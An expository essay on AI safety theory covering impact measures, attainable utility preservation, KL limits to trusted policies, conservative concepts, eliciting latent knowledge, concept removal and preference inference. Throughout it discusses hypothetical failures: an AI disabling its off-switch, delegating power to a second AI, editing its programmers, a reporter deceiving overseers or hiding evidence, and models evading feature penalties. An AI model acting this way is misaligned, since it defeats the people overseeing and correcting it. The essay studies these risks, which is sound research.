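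The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. A third environment required the agent to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner. The table gives the results for the version of the penalty that accounts for travel time and penalises only decreases in reachability. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 means the agent behaved in the undesirable way.

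| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Never having acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

In the sushi and vase environments, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. Stepwise inaction can also fail as a baseline, because doing nothing isn't always safe. If a self-driving car stops steering on a winding road, it will crash and spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the car would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects still typically uses some form of inaction as its baseline.

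### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's approach is to ask what an action does to the AI's ability to achieve goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the AI a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it can expect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

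PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The AI then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for its main task, λ determines how cautious it is, and SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, each with a value of 10 if it does nothing. Taking a shortcut through a machine would change these values to 4, 10 and 13. The penalty is the total change, 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. Dividing this by the scale of 30 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2. Increases count as well as decreases because an AI that disabled its off-switch would become better able to achieve almost any goal.

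The argument for independence from representation is that these values don't depend on what we call the states. If we rename every state and translate the goals accordingly, the same actions lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities, so every Q stays the same. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues that people also judge impact by how it affects their goals. For example, failing a crucial exam changes very little of the physical world, but it matters a great deal to the student's plans.

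This improves on distances between states, but it works only if the goals can be translated. The essay concedes that an ontology must be able to represent what one cares about, and that a model with a single state would be useless. In the discussion below it, a commenter asks what should happen to a person who wants the local ghosts to be happy. An AI could preserve her ability to believe that they are happy, which would reward deception, or her ability to make them happy, which means nothing if there are no ghosts.

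Unlike renaming states, dividing them more finely can change the measured impact. The published version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) draws auxiliary goals at random, by assigning each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and gives them all equal weight. In the room with the vase, suppose a goal's value is the reward of the best state the AI can reach. With four states, two of which have an intact vase, the best one has an intact vase half the time, so breaking the vase affects half of all random goals. With 198 states, still only two with an intact vase, it affects one in 99. In a model detailed enough to include air molecules, random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air.

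Before the published version, Turner proposed an idealised version that includes every goal a program can compute. It gives a goal whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is a simplicity prior over goals, so the choice of language matters again. This version divides each penalty by that of a small reference action, such as making one paper clip. The weights need not add up to 1, so in some language the goal of making paper clips could have a weight of 1/2 and all the other goals a combined weight of only 1/1,000. If making one paper clip changes the attainable value of that goal by 0.01, the reference penalty is about 0.005. A catastrophe that doesn't affect the AI's ability to make paper clips has a penalty of at most 0.001, so it counts for at most a fifth as much as making one paper clip. A language can produce this result by making the other goals' programs only about ten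 bits longer.

Turner replies that the exact choice of goals should hardly matter, because money, energy and freedom of action are useful for nearly all of them. If an action greatly increases or reduces the AI's power, it will change how well the AI can achieve most goals. The gridworld experiments support this to some extent, though none of the environments had air molecules. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five environments, normally with 30 random goals, and found that five goals were enough. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed the test in which it should have left its off-switch alone, because it compared the consequences only one step ahead, before the shutdown would have happened.

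Random goals became impractical in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) instead used a single auxiliary goal, derived from a neural network trained to compress images of the game. The agent could then complete its task while preserving the fragile green patterns that an ordinary agent destroyed. But the impact measure now depends on the features the network has learned.

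Later work has gone further in this direction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with values that the agent estimates by imagining situations. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from language models. In a text-based game, this reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, against a target of 10 per cent. Such scores are useful because the language models already have something like human concepts, but they are not guaranteed to stay the same if the representation changes.

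*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out another problem with AUP, which is that it directly preserves the agent's own options rather than other people's. A patient's freedom to leave the hospital counts only if losing it changes what the AI can do. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that follows from this. An AI penalized for gaining power can build a second AI and let that one gain the power, because the measure covers only the first AI's abilities.

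### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to avoid measuring the world is to limit how far the AI's behaviour departs from a policy that people trust. Developers of language models already do this when they train a model to earn rewards, by penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version that merely imitates human text. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the AI's policy π from the reference policy β:

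KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log₂ ( π(a) / β(a) )

where the sum covers all actions a. If the reference policy takes some action once in a million times and the AI always takes it, the divergence is about 20 bits. If the reference policy never takes it, the divergence is infinite.

Renaming the actions doesn't change this number, since every term stays the same. Splitting an action into several variants doesn't change it either, provided both policies choose among the variants in the same proportions. That is an advantage over some other measures. Turner and colleagues reject empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future observations, because it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding".

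However, the divergence depends on the reference policy, which in practice imitates people the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a good imitation may not be enough. Training makes the human policy's divergence from the imitation small, but safety requires a small divergence in the other direction, from the AI's policy to the human one. Suppose a nurse would never falsify a record, but her imitator does so one time in a million. The nurse's divergence from the imitator is about a millionth of a bit. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the nurse.

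Their main result concerns an ideal imitator that starts from a simplicity prior over programs. One of these programs copies the nurse until something happens that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. It is only slightly longer than a program that copies her throughout, and both fit any record of her past behaviour equally well, so this is another version of grue. If the first program is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, so the AI can adopt that behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about Δ bits.

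The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound. With more data, some events are no longer unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extremely slowly. A better language wouldn't solve the problem either. It could change Δ by the translation constants, but every universal language gives short descriptions to some new events and to the goal of maximising reward. Cohen and colleagues also found signs of the effect when they trained a language model to earn rewards, though the results were bad rather than catastrophic.

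Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. It is also unchanged by renaming, but it is a worse limit. Even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the nurse, a limit of 1 per cent permits an AI that behaves exactly like her 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the rest of the time. Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep the KL divergence and change the imitator so that it asks for help when it is uncertain instead of guessing. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version cannot be computed and they had no way to test it.

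### Optimisation against the measure

An impact measure can be right about almost every plan and still fail, because an AI doesn't choose its plans at random. Suppose the AI compares a million plans. Most are modest and worth up to 10 points. A few thousand are drastic and worth 100, but the measure subtracts 1,000 from each of them except one, whose effects it misses entirely. A random choice would almost never land on that plan, but an AI that looks for the highest score will always choose it, because it scores 100 and no other plan scores more than 10.

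When resources are limited, an AI can also do better on the things a measure counts by taking resources from the things it ignores. In a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, optimising only some of the features that people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless the specification of its goal contains an astronomical number of bits. With a modest number of bits, the AI can still do better than people do now, but only if its capabilities are limited.

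Two languages can give similar lengths to nearly all plans but differ by hundreds of bits on a few. If a limit in M blocks a rewarding plan, the AI has a reason to look for a version that M describes unusually briefly, which may be one of those few. Lowering the limit by 400 bits still works under this search because it covers every plan, but a high correlation between the two languages is not enough.

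Arbital gives examples of what the search might find. An AI that has to cure cancer with the least possible impact might kill as many people as it saves, to keep the death rate unchanged. It might edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had never acted. If disturbing the weather counts as impact, the AI might first build a machine to control the weather, so that its later actions no longer disturb it. In each case the AI reduces the measured impact by doing something people would consider enormous.

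Armstrong and Levinstein defend against such plans by using a very large number of variables. A plan that evades one variable will probably disturb another, and the AI has to satisfy all of them at once. That should make loopholes rarer, especially if the variables are very different, but nobody has shown that billions of them would be enough.

Arbital also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure: listing a plan's largest effects so that human supervisors can decide which ones to allow. The measure then needn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, and overstating an effect only wastes some of the supervisors' time. An effect that the measure misses is still dangerous. The danger grows if the AI keeps revising its plan until the supervisors approve, because each revision could introduce an effect that the list leaves out.

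## Can an AI be held to simple concepts if it encodes them differently from us?

Besides limiting an AI's impact, a designer can restrict the concepts that define its goal. One very early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. The article *conservative concept*, which describes an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how this could go wrong. The AI would learn the simplest concept that separated smiling faces from everything else in its training data, then satisfy it as fully as possible. It might fill everything within reach with molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than of smiling people.

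### Simple and narrow concepts

Yudkowsky's remedy is to use a conservative concept, one that is simple but allows as few instances as possible. Suppose the examples are the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is a compromise between "all odd numbers", which is simple, and "only these four", which is narrow. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly narrower and more complicated than that compromise.

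A two-part description is one way to weigh a concept's simplicity against its narrowness. The first part states the concept, and the second picks out each example from the numbers the concept allows. Suppose it takes 10 bits to state "odd", 20 to state "prime", another 15 to state the range from 3 to 19, and 10 for each number on a list.

| Concept | Bits to state it | Numbers it admits | Bits to pick out four examples | Total |
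|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers below 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 36 | 46 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 25 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 35 | 7 | 11 | 46 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 48 |

The total favours the odd numbers from 3 to 19. In a language where "prime" took 10 bits and "odd" took 20, the same examples would favour the primes from 3 to 19, with a total of 36 bits against 48 for the odd numbers. But those two concepts differ only on 9 and 15. Without the range, they would differ on about 330 of the numbers below 1,000. Limiting the range leaves fewer cases in which the choice of concept matters, although that choice still depends on the language.

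In the article's main example, people show an AI five burritos and five other things, and they want a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest boundary need not exclude poisoned burritos unless someone included some among the negative examples. Even then, an AI that had learned to avoid botulinum toxin might still use ricin. A narrow boundary could exclude every poison, because none of the five burritos contained any.

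Whether it would do so depends on how we count burritos. Suppose we count recipes, one possible recipe in ten is poisonous, and the clause "not poisonous" takes 20 bits. The clause saves only 0.15 bits per example, so it takes about 130 safe burritos to justify it. If we count arrangements of molecules instead, each additional substance multiplies the number of possible burritos enormously, so a single example justifies the clause. That example also justifies clauses that rule out nearly every other burrito. The AI's ontology therefore affects narrowness as well as simplicity.

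The boundary has to apply to burritos rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Yudkowsky's proposal also covers plans. A conservative AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a burrito with nanomachines, or flag the unusual step for a person to check. The article concedes that even a simple, narrow concept might include dangerous instances, and that a powerful enough search would find them.

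### An intended concept and an unintended one

Suppose an AI manages pain relief in a hospital, and the staff want it to learn the concept "not in pain" from labelled cases. The concept "shows no signs of pain" fits those cases just as well. Its definition lists signs such as groaning, grimacing and a raised pulse. As before, people use the language H and the AI uses M, with interpreters of 400 and 600 bits. M builds its concepts from monitor readings, which makes the signs relatively easy to define.

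| Concept | Length in H | Length in M |
|---|---|---|
| Not in pain (intended) | 300 | 500 |
| Shows no signs of pain (unintended) | 340 | 440 |

A simplicity prior favours the intended concept by 40 bits in H, or about a trillion to one, but favours the unintended one by 60 bits in M, or about a billion billion to one. A 450-bit limit in M would be even worse, because it would permit the unintended concept and forbid the intended one. An AI that then looked for the surest way to remove all signs of pain might choose a drug that paralyses patients but leaves them awake.

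More examples help only if they include cases where the concepts disagree. If the staff label 90 per cent of these cases correctly, each correct label multiplies the odds in favour of the intended concept by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. The intended concept gains an average of about 2.5 bits per case, so about 24 cases cancel the 60-bit disadvantage.

| How often the concepts disagree in training | Examples needed, on average |
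|---|---|
| One case in 10 | 240 |
| One case in 1,000 | 24,000 |
| One case in a million | 24 million |
| Never | No number is enough |

A designer can save time by searching for cases where the concepts disagree and asking the staff to label those. This works for a patient who groans in her sleep but feels nothing, but it fails for a paralysed patient whose pain the staff can't detect. They would label her comfortable, and every such label would count in favour of the unintended concept.

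In a comment on the conservative proposal, Christiano (2016) distinguishes two situations. In the first, people have a procedure that would identify a real burrito given enough time. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will then do well by producing things that fit it, without a special rule about concepts. In the second, people only hope that the AI will extend the concept to new cases as they intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. The paralysed patient is a case of the second kind unless someone finds a better test for pain.

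### A translator or a model of people

The AI may know that the patient is in pain, for instance because it needs to know this to predict her hormone levels. If so, the staff could try asking it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses how to train an AI to answer such questions honestly.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a vault that holds a diamond and is run by an AI that predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the footage looks fine, but the AI must represent the theft somewhere to predict the footage correctly. They add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it, and train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

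A *direct translator* would learn which parts of the AI's model correspond to "the diamond is in the room" and read the answer off them. A *human simulator* would work out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. Both give the same answers in training, but if the footage is faked well enough to fool a person, only the direct translator reports the theft.

A penalty on the reporter's complexity favours the translator only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the AI's model. But locating them can take any number of bits if the AI's model is different enough from ours.

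Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The AI models every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells in each large block are on, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that sit still, flicker or glide. To find an object, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, while the simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, which barely get longer when the objects consist of more cells.

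Suppose there are five kinds of object, and people's rules for them take 2,000 bits. Each object fills a square box with a pattern with no regularities, so describing it takes one bit per cell.

| Side of the box, in cells | Translator for one object | Translator for all five | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 500 | about 2,000 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 8,000 | about 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 | about 2,000 |

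The penalty selects the translator when objects are small. When objects have 40 cells, it selects the translator only if the designer trains a separate reporter for each kind of object, as Christiano and colleagues also suggest. At 100 cells, it selects the simulator even with separate reporters. People's reasoning is the same in every row, so which reporter the penalty selects depends on the mismatch between the AI's way of describing the world and ours.

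The simulator may take even fewer bits to describe than this. A good predictor probably already contains a model of people, and a reporter that can use that model needs only enough bits to locate it. Christiano and colleagues think such sharing is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together.

A penalty on computing time might also favour the translator, since it can reuse work that the predictor has already done. This fails if simulating a person takes little computation compared with searching a huge model. Another idea is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, because a real translation should fit only one. But a simulator can meet this requirement by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it is the wrong one. Testing whether a reporter helps to predict people might expose a simulator, but Alignment Research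 Center's *ELK prize results* argues that the simulator could be scrambled so that it performs badly on those tests.

Looking for odd patterns across many answers is more promising because it uses probabilities instead of lengths. Suppose that after an action that looks innocent to people, the AI expects a thief to fool the camera 49 per cent of the time and, independently, the vault to stop the thief 1 per cent of the time. The diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted footage, and a simulator attributes this to either tampering or a successful defence, as a person would. It reports each about 25 per cent of the time but hardly ever both together, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The translator's answers show no such pattern. But a simulator could learn to hide the pattern, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this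 might take less computation than translating honestly.

### What the remedies guarantee and exclude

One response to the mismatch is to give the AI a library of human concepts and count only the length of what it adds. This is the conditional description length K(x | L), where L is the library. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the word "horse". One line of a dictionary explains it to a Chinese speaker, but people who have never seen a horse need a description of the animal's anatomy and behaviour.

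In the hospital example, the library could contain the 600-bit interpreter for H. If using it takes 10 bits, "not in pain" takes at most 310 bits in M instead of 500, and "shows no signs of pain" takes at most 350 instead of 440. The intended concept, "not in pain", is now simpler, unless some mixture of H and M describes "shows no signs of pain" even more briefly.

This guarantees that concepts with short human definitions stay short for the AI. It doesn't make any concept longer, so an unwanted concept that takes 200 bits in M still takes at most about 200. The designer could exclude it only by requiring definitions written entirely in the library's terms. The AI could then lose useful concepts that people have no words for. For example, a pattern in brain scans that takes 150 bits in M might take 550 in H, and a limit of 450 would exclude it.

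A designer could use a safety margin instead of building a library. As with plans, a concept that is simpler by more than 1,000 bits in one language is also simpler in the other. But the gaps in the example are only 40 and 60 bits, so the AI would have to leave undecided which concept is simpler. A limit on length needs a margin of 400 bits. To enforce a limit of 450 bits in H, the designer would have to allow only 50 in M, which excludes both concepts and nearly everything else. Hu suggests a much smaller margin, just large enough to cover errors in estimating lengths. That makes decisions more stable but doesn't protect against a change of language.

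Requiring a concept to be simple in several languages can exclude the intended concept and admit a proxy for it. If the limit is 450 bits in both H and M, "shows no signs of pain" passes because it takes 340 bits in H and 440 in M, but "not in pain" fails because it takes 500 in M.

It is safer to require agreement about cases. The AI could keep every concept that fits the examples and takes at most 450 bits in either language, and count a patient as comfortable only if all of these concepts apply. As long as the intended concept is among them, no patient in pain can count as comfortable. However, the AI may never accept a new case. "Not in pain, and not patient number 7,312" also fits the examples, and singling out one person among eight billion takes only about 33 bits. With 150 bits to spare in H, such a concept exists for every new patient. A lower limit would exclude these concepts but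 may also exclude the intended one, and then a patient in pain could count as comfortable.

Someone still has to decide which way of extending the concept is right. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses this problem through examples, such as what should happen to the concept of mass when an AI learns about special relativity.

Another remedy is to test whether a short message lets another agent rebuild the concept. Hu describes how such messages could work. Someone who points out a cat in the first frame of a video doesn't need to list all the pixels it occupies later, because a viewer can follow it from there. Formally, a concept splits a record of experience I into two parts, A and B, such that I and either part determine the other. The sender transmits a short seed for each part, Â and B̂. The receiver has the same record and looks for the split that minimises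 K(A | Â) + K(B | B̂). Hu proves that, up to logarithmic terms, the best split satisfies

K(Â) + K(B̂) ≥ K(A) + K(B) − K(I)

The right-hand side is the number of bits that the two parts repeat. The inequality holds because one possible split puts the whole record in A and scores at most K(I), so the best split's score can't be higher than K(I). The best split's score plus the lengths of the seeds gives enough bits to describe both parts. For example, if the record takes 10,000 bits and the parts take 3,000 and 7,200, the seeds must take at least 200 bits between them.

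A short seed therefore guarantees that the concept divides the record without much repetition, but not that it is the concept people meant, since "shows no signs of pain" may have an equally short seed. The staff could still use the idea as a test. The AI would show them ten patients, they would sort some new ones by the concept they had inferred, and the designer would compare their answers with the AI's. If the new patients included one whom everyone knew to be paralysed and in pain, the comparison would probably reveal the mistake. Under this test, the AI couldn't use any concept that people can't learn from a few examples, which would again rule out the pattern in the brain scans.

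In the forum post *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, the reporter has to communicate with a second model, which predicts the footage using only the reporter's answers to human questions. A simulator's answers leave out whatever people can't see, so the predictions get worse in cases that require superhuman understanding. The translator's answers keep everything that human concepts can express but lose any other knowledge. The two models might also learn a private code, such as using certain answers as signals, in which case good predictions wouldn't show that the answers were honest.

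### Removing concepts from trained models

In trained models, researchers have mostly tried the reverse, removing particular concepts. This is a useful test because it requires finding a human concept in the model's own encoding.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied models that generate images from text. They define κ as the share of a concept's region in the model's internal space that other concepts also occupy. They then prove, under assumptions they tested, that removing the concept must shift the model's representations of other concepts by an average of at least

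κ (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability, across all prompts, that the removed concept still appears, and L describes how sensitive the images are to internal changes. They estimated κ as 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog", so for the same ε and L, the minimum damage is more than three times as high for dogs as for castles. The actual damage can be higher in either case.

None of the 13 removal methods in the comparison avoided the trade-off. With STEREO, the most thorough one, the score for how well related concepts survived fell to 32 for castles and 1.8 for dogs. A gentler method kept that score at 85 on average, but the removed concept still came back in about a quarter of indirect tests. For example, asking for a jockey at a racetrack can produce a horse.

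How much concepts overlap also depends on the encoding. In one image generator's text encoder, nine out of ten concepts overlapped with others, while another's showed no measurable overlap for the five concepts tested. Removing a concept from the second generator still damaged related ones, so concepts that are separate in one part of a model may overlap in another.

A network can also retain a concept that seems to be gone. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to represent 16 features in four dimensions, then to stop reporting one of them. The output for that feature then scored 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number in the network raised the score to 0.815. Removing the feature's internal direction erased it but more than doubled the error on another feature that shared the direction. Limiting the concepts an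 AI reports using may therefore leave forbidden concepts in the network.

Language models have the same problem, because they can often relearn what developers removed. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, and then retrained the models on a few paragraphs about each. With earlier erasure methods, one retrained model recovered to between 70 and 76 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25. When they also edited the vectors that represent individual words, it recovered to only 35 per cent. Its accuracy on similar topics was 76 per cent, compared with 91 when they instead added random noise to the same vectors.

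Forbidding a fixed list of internal features is closer to what a concept restriction would do, and training can get around it. Models that learn to give bad financial advice often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features that controlled this side effect and penalised the model for strengthening them. A strong penalty cut harmful answers from 40 to 2.8 per cent but also made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. A milder one reduced harmful answers by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects and raised incoherence by only 2.7 percentage points. But the harmful behaviour returned with longer training. Further tests suggested that the model had found other features with the same effect. Penalising those as well kept the behaviour lower but did not eliminate it.

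A designer can avoid some of this by deciding in advance where a model will store a subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a 254-million-parameter model for biology. They trained the model on Wikipedia, letting texts labelled as biology change only that part, and then deleted it. At equal performance on other subjects, including those close to biology, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology or also medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 6 per cent more computation. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 13 million after a standard removal method. People still have to recognise which texts are about biology, because the human concept enters through the labels, but the method works despite some labelling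 mistakes.

Storing something in a chosen place doesn't always make it safe to delete. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a related method to confine memorised passages to certain neurons. The model was worse than a standard one even before the researchers removed those neurons. The longer it trained, the more removing them damaged the rest of what it had learned.

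## Inferring human preferences by simplicity fails in every reasonable language

A designer who can't write down a safe goal could let the AI work out what people want by watching what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The AI looks for a *reward function* that would explain people's behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation.

The usual methods of inferring preferences assume that people choose the best action apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic, and an AI that took them for preferences would help people repeat them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a simplicity prior can't distinguish preferences from mistakes, and their argument hardly depends on the choice of description language.

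### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Her behaviour is a policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. They assume the AI already knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

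Suppose a hospital patient goes outside to smoke ten times a day and tells the nurses that she wants to quit. She may value her health but have a planner that gives in to cravings, or she may value smoking and the nurses' approval and have a planner that pursues both rationally. Both pairs of values and planner can predict when she smokes and what she says.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that reproduces the patient's behaviour. Suppose the reward is for owning as many umbrellas as possible, and the planner ignores the reward and always does what the patient does. This pair fits her behaviour perfectly, by treating her as someone who wants umbrellas but is very bad at collecting them. Her behaviour therefore puts no limit on what she might want. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the AI does, there is some reward function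 under which its regret (how far it falls short of the best achievable reward) is at least half the largest possible.

### Three degenerate pairs

A simplicity prior penalises the umbrellas, because describing them takes extra bits and explains nothing. But it favours other pairs that are no more useful, and Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them. The lengths in the table assume that the shortest program for the patient's policy is a million bits long, and that the extra instructions for the three pairs take 30, 60 and 80 bits.

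| Pair | Planner | Reward | Length at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Does what she does, whatever the reward | Always 0 | 1,000,030 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she would do, 0 for anything else | 1,000,060 |
| Negated greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she would do, 0 for anything else | 1,000,080 |

For any pair that fits, applying its planner to its reward produces her policy, so if that step takes 20 bits, the pair must take at least 999,980 bits. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within 100 bits of the shortest possible pair.

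An AI that adopted the indifferent pair's reward would have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. With the greedy pair's reward, it would prefer that she keep acting exactly as she does, and with the negated one, it would prefer that she do anything else.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defends an explanation rather like the indifferent pair on its merits. It appeals to Occam's razor to support an account of human behaviour with no built-in utility function, in which people learn patterns of appropriate behaviour from their society and their preferences result from that process. This may be good psychology, but it doesn't give an AI a reward to maximise.

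### The intended reward and its opposite

The negative of a planner, −p, does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. If we negate both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose the intended account is that the patient wants to be healthy but often fails to act on it. On another account, she wants to be ill and is even worse at getting what she wants. If the instruction to negate a pair takes 20 bits, the two accounts differ in length by at most 20 bits, because negating either one produces the other. In an ordinary programming language the difference may be even smaller, since one program maximizes where the other minimizes, and the signs in the reward change.

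A one-bit difference in length can determine what the AI does. Suppose the AI considers only these two accounts and maximises expected reward. If the intended account is one bit shorter, it has probability 2/3, so the expected reward is 2/3 R − 1/3 R = R/3, and the AI does what is best for the patient. If the opposite account is one bit shorter, the expected reward is −R/3, and the AI does what is worst for her. If they are equally long, the expected reward is zero whatever the AI does, so it has no reason to choose one outcome over another. Observing her behaviour cannot change these probabilities, because both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

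In physics, too, different theories can make the same predictions. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Believing this theory would do no harm, since a physicist who did would make the same predictions as everyone else. Preferences are different because an AI acts on the ones it infers. A commenter on the post gives the example of an AI that explains coffee drinking as a mistake by people who would rather do without it. With another model of human irrationality, the AI could also conclude that people want heroin and that not trying it is their mistake.

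### Which languages count as reasonable

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in languages contrived to favour the intended pair. They therefore require only that the language have short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, building a planner that ignores its input, and negating a pair. They call a language "c-reasonable" if turning a pair that fits the human's behaviour into a degenerate or negated one adds at most c bits to its length. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits. They leave the question of how small c should be to intuition, but each operation takes only a few lines in ordinary programming languages.

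Changing the language could change the verdicts of the criteria in earlier sections, but it hardly changes the verdict here. Switching from the human language H to the AI's language M might add 600 bits to the patient's policy, but the degenerate pairs would still be close to the minimum, because M also has short instructions for ignoring an input or changing a sign. Proving that all sensible languages agree would not fix the criterion, since in each of them it barely distinguishes what the patient wants from its opposite.

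A language could separate the intended pair from its opposite by 1,000 bits only if negation took at least 1,000 bits to express. That alone wouldn't be enough, because a language in which negation took just as many bits could favour the opposite pair. Whoever designed the language would have to know which pair to favour, which is what the AI was supposed to find out. The choice needn't be arbitrary, but it would be based on a judgement about what people want.

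Measuring length in the language of the people the AI serves does not help either. If that language has a short word for pain, rewards for relieving pain and for causing it both have short descriptions.

### Is the intended pair really longer?

The result about opposites follows directly from the definitions. The claim that the degenerate pairs beat the intended one also requires the intended pair to be longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that human biases are intricate. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Any division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes therefore includes many choices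 that the behaviour doesn't settle. People have also looked for a simple way to make the division for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but the patient's policy is complex too. If her brain applies something like this planner to something like this reward, the intended pair may be the shortest way to generate her policy. The degenerate pairs have to contain a program for that policy, so they would then be slightly longer.

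The best reply is that the intended pair contains information that the policy may lack. It determines how far her choice falls short of the best one in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs determine this only trivially, for example by implying that she never falls short. If no short program can work out her shortfalls from her policy alone, the intended pair must be longer than the policy by roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify them. Nobody has found such a program or proved that none exists, so the conjecture is plausible but not established. If it is false, a simplicity prior might well reject the degenerate pairs, since a lead of even 50 bits would be overwhelming, but it would still have the problem of opposites.

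Counting computation time makes little difference. The greedy pair's planner compares all the available actions, and its reward runs the patient's policy for each one. With 16 actions, this takes about 16 times as long as running the policy once, but Levin's variant of K adds only the logarithm of the running time, so the increase is just 4 bits. A measure that adds the running time itself would penalise the pair heavily, but Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward's program, find the copy of the policy inside, and run it once. The indifferent planner doesn't need this trick because it ignores the reward.

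Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could get round this requirement.

### Normative assumptions

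People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, and an AI would need some of them too.

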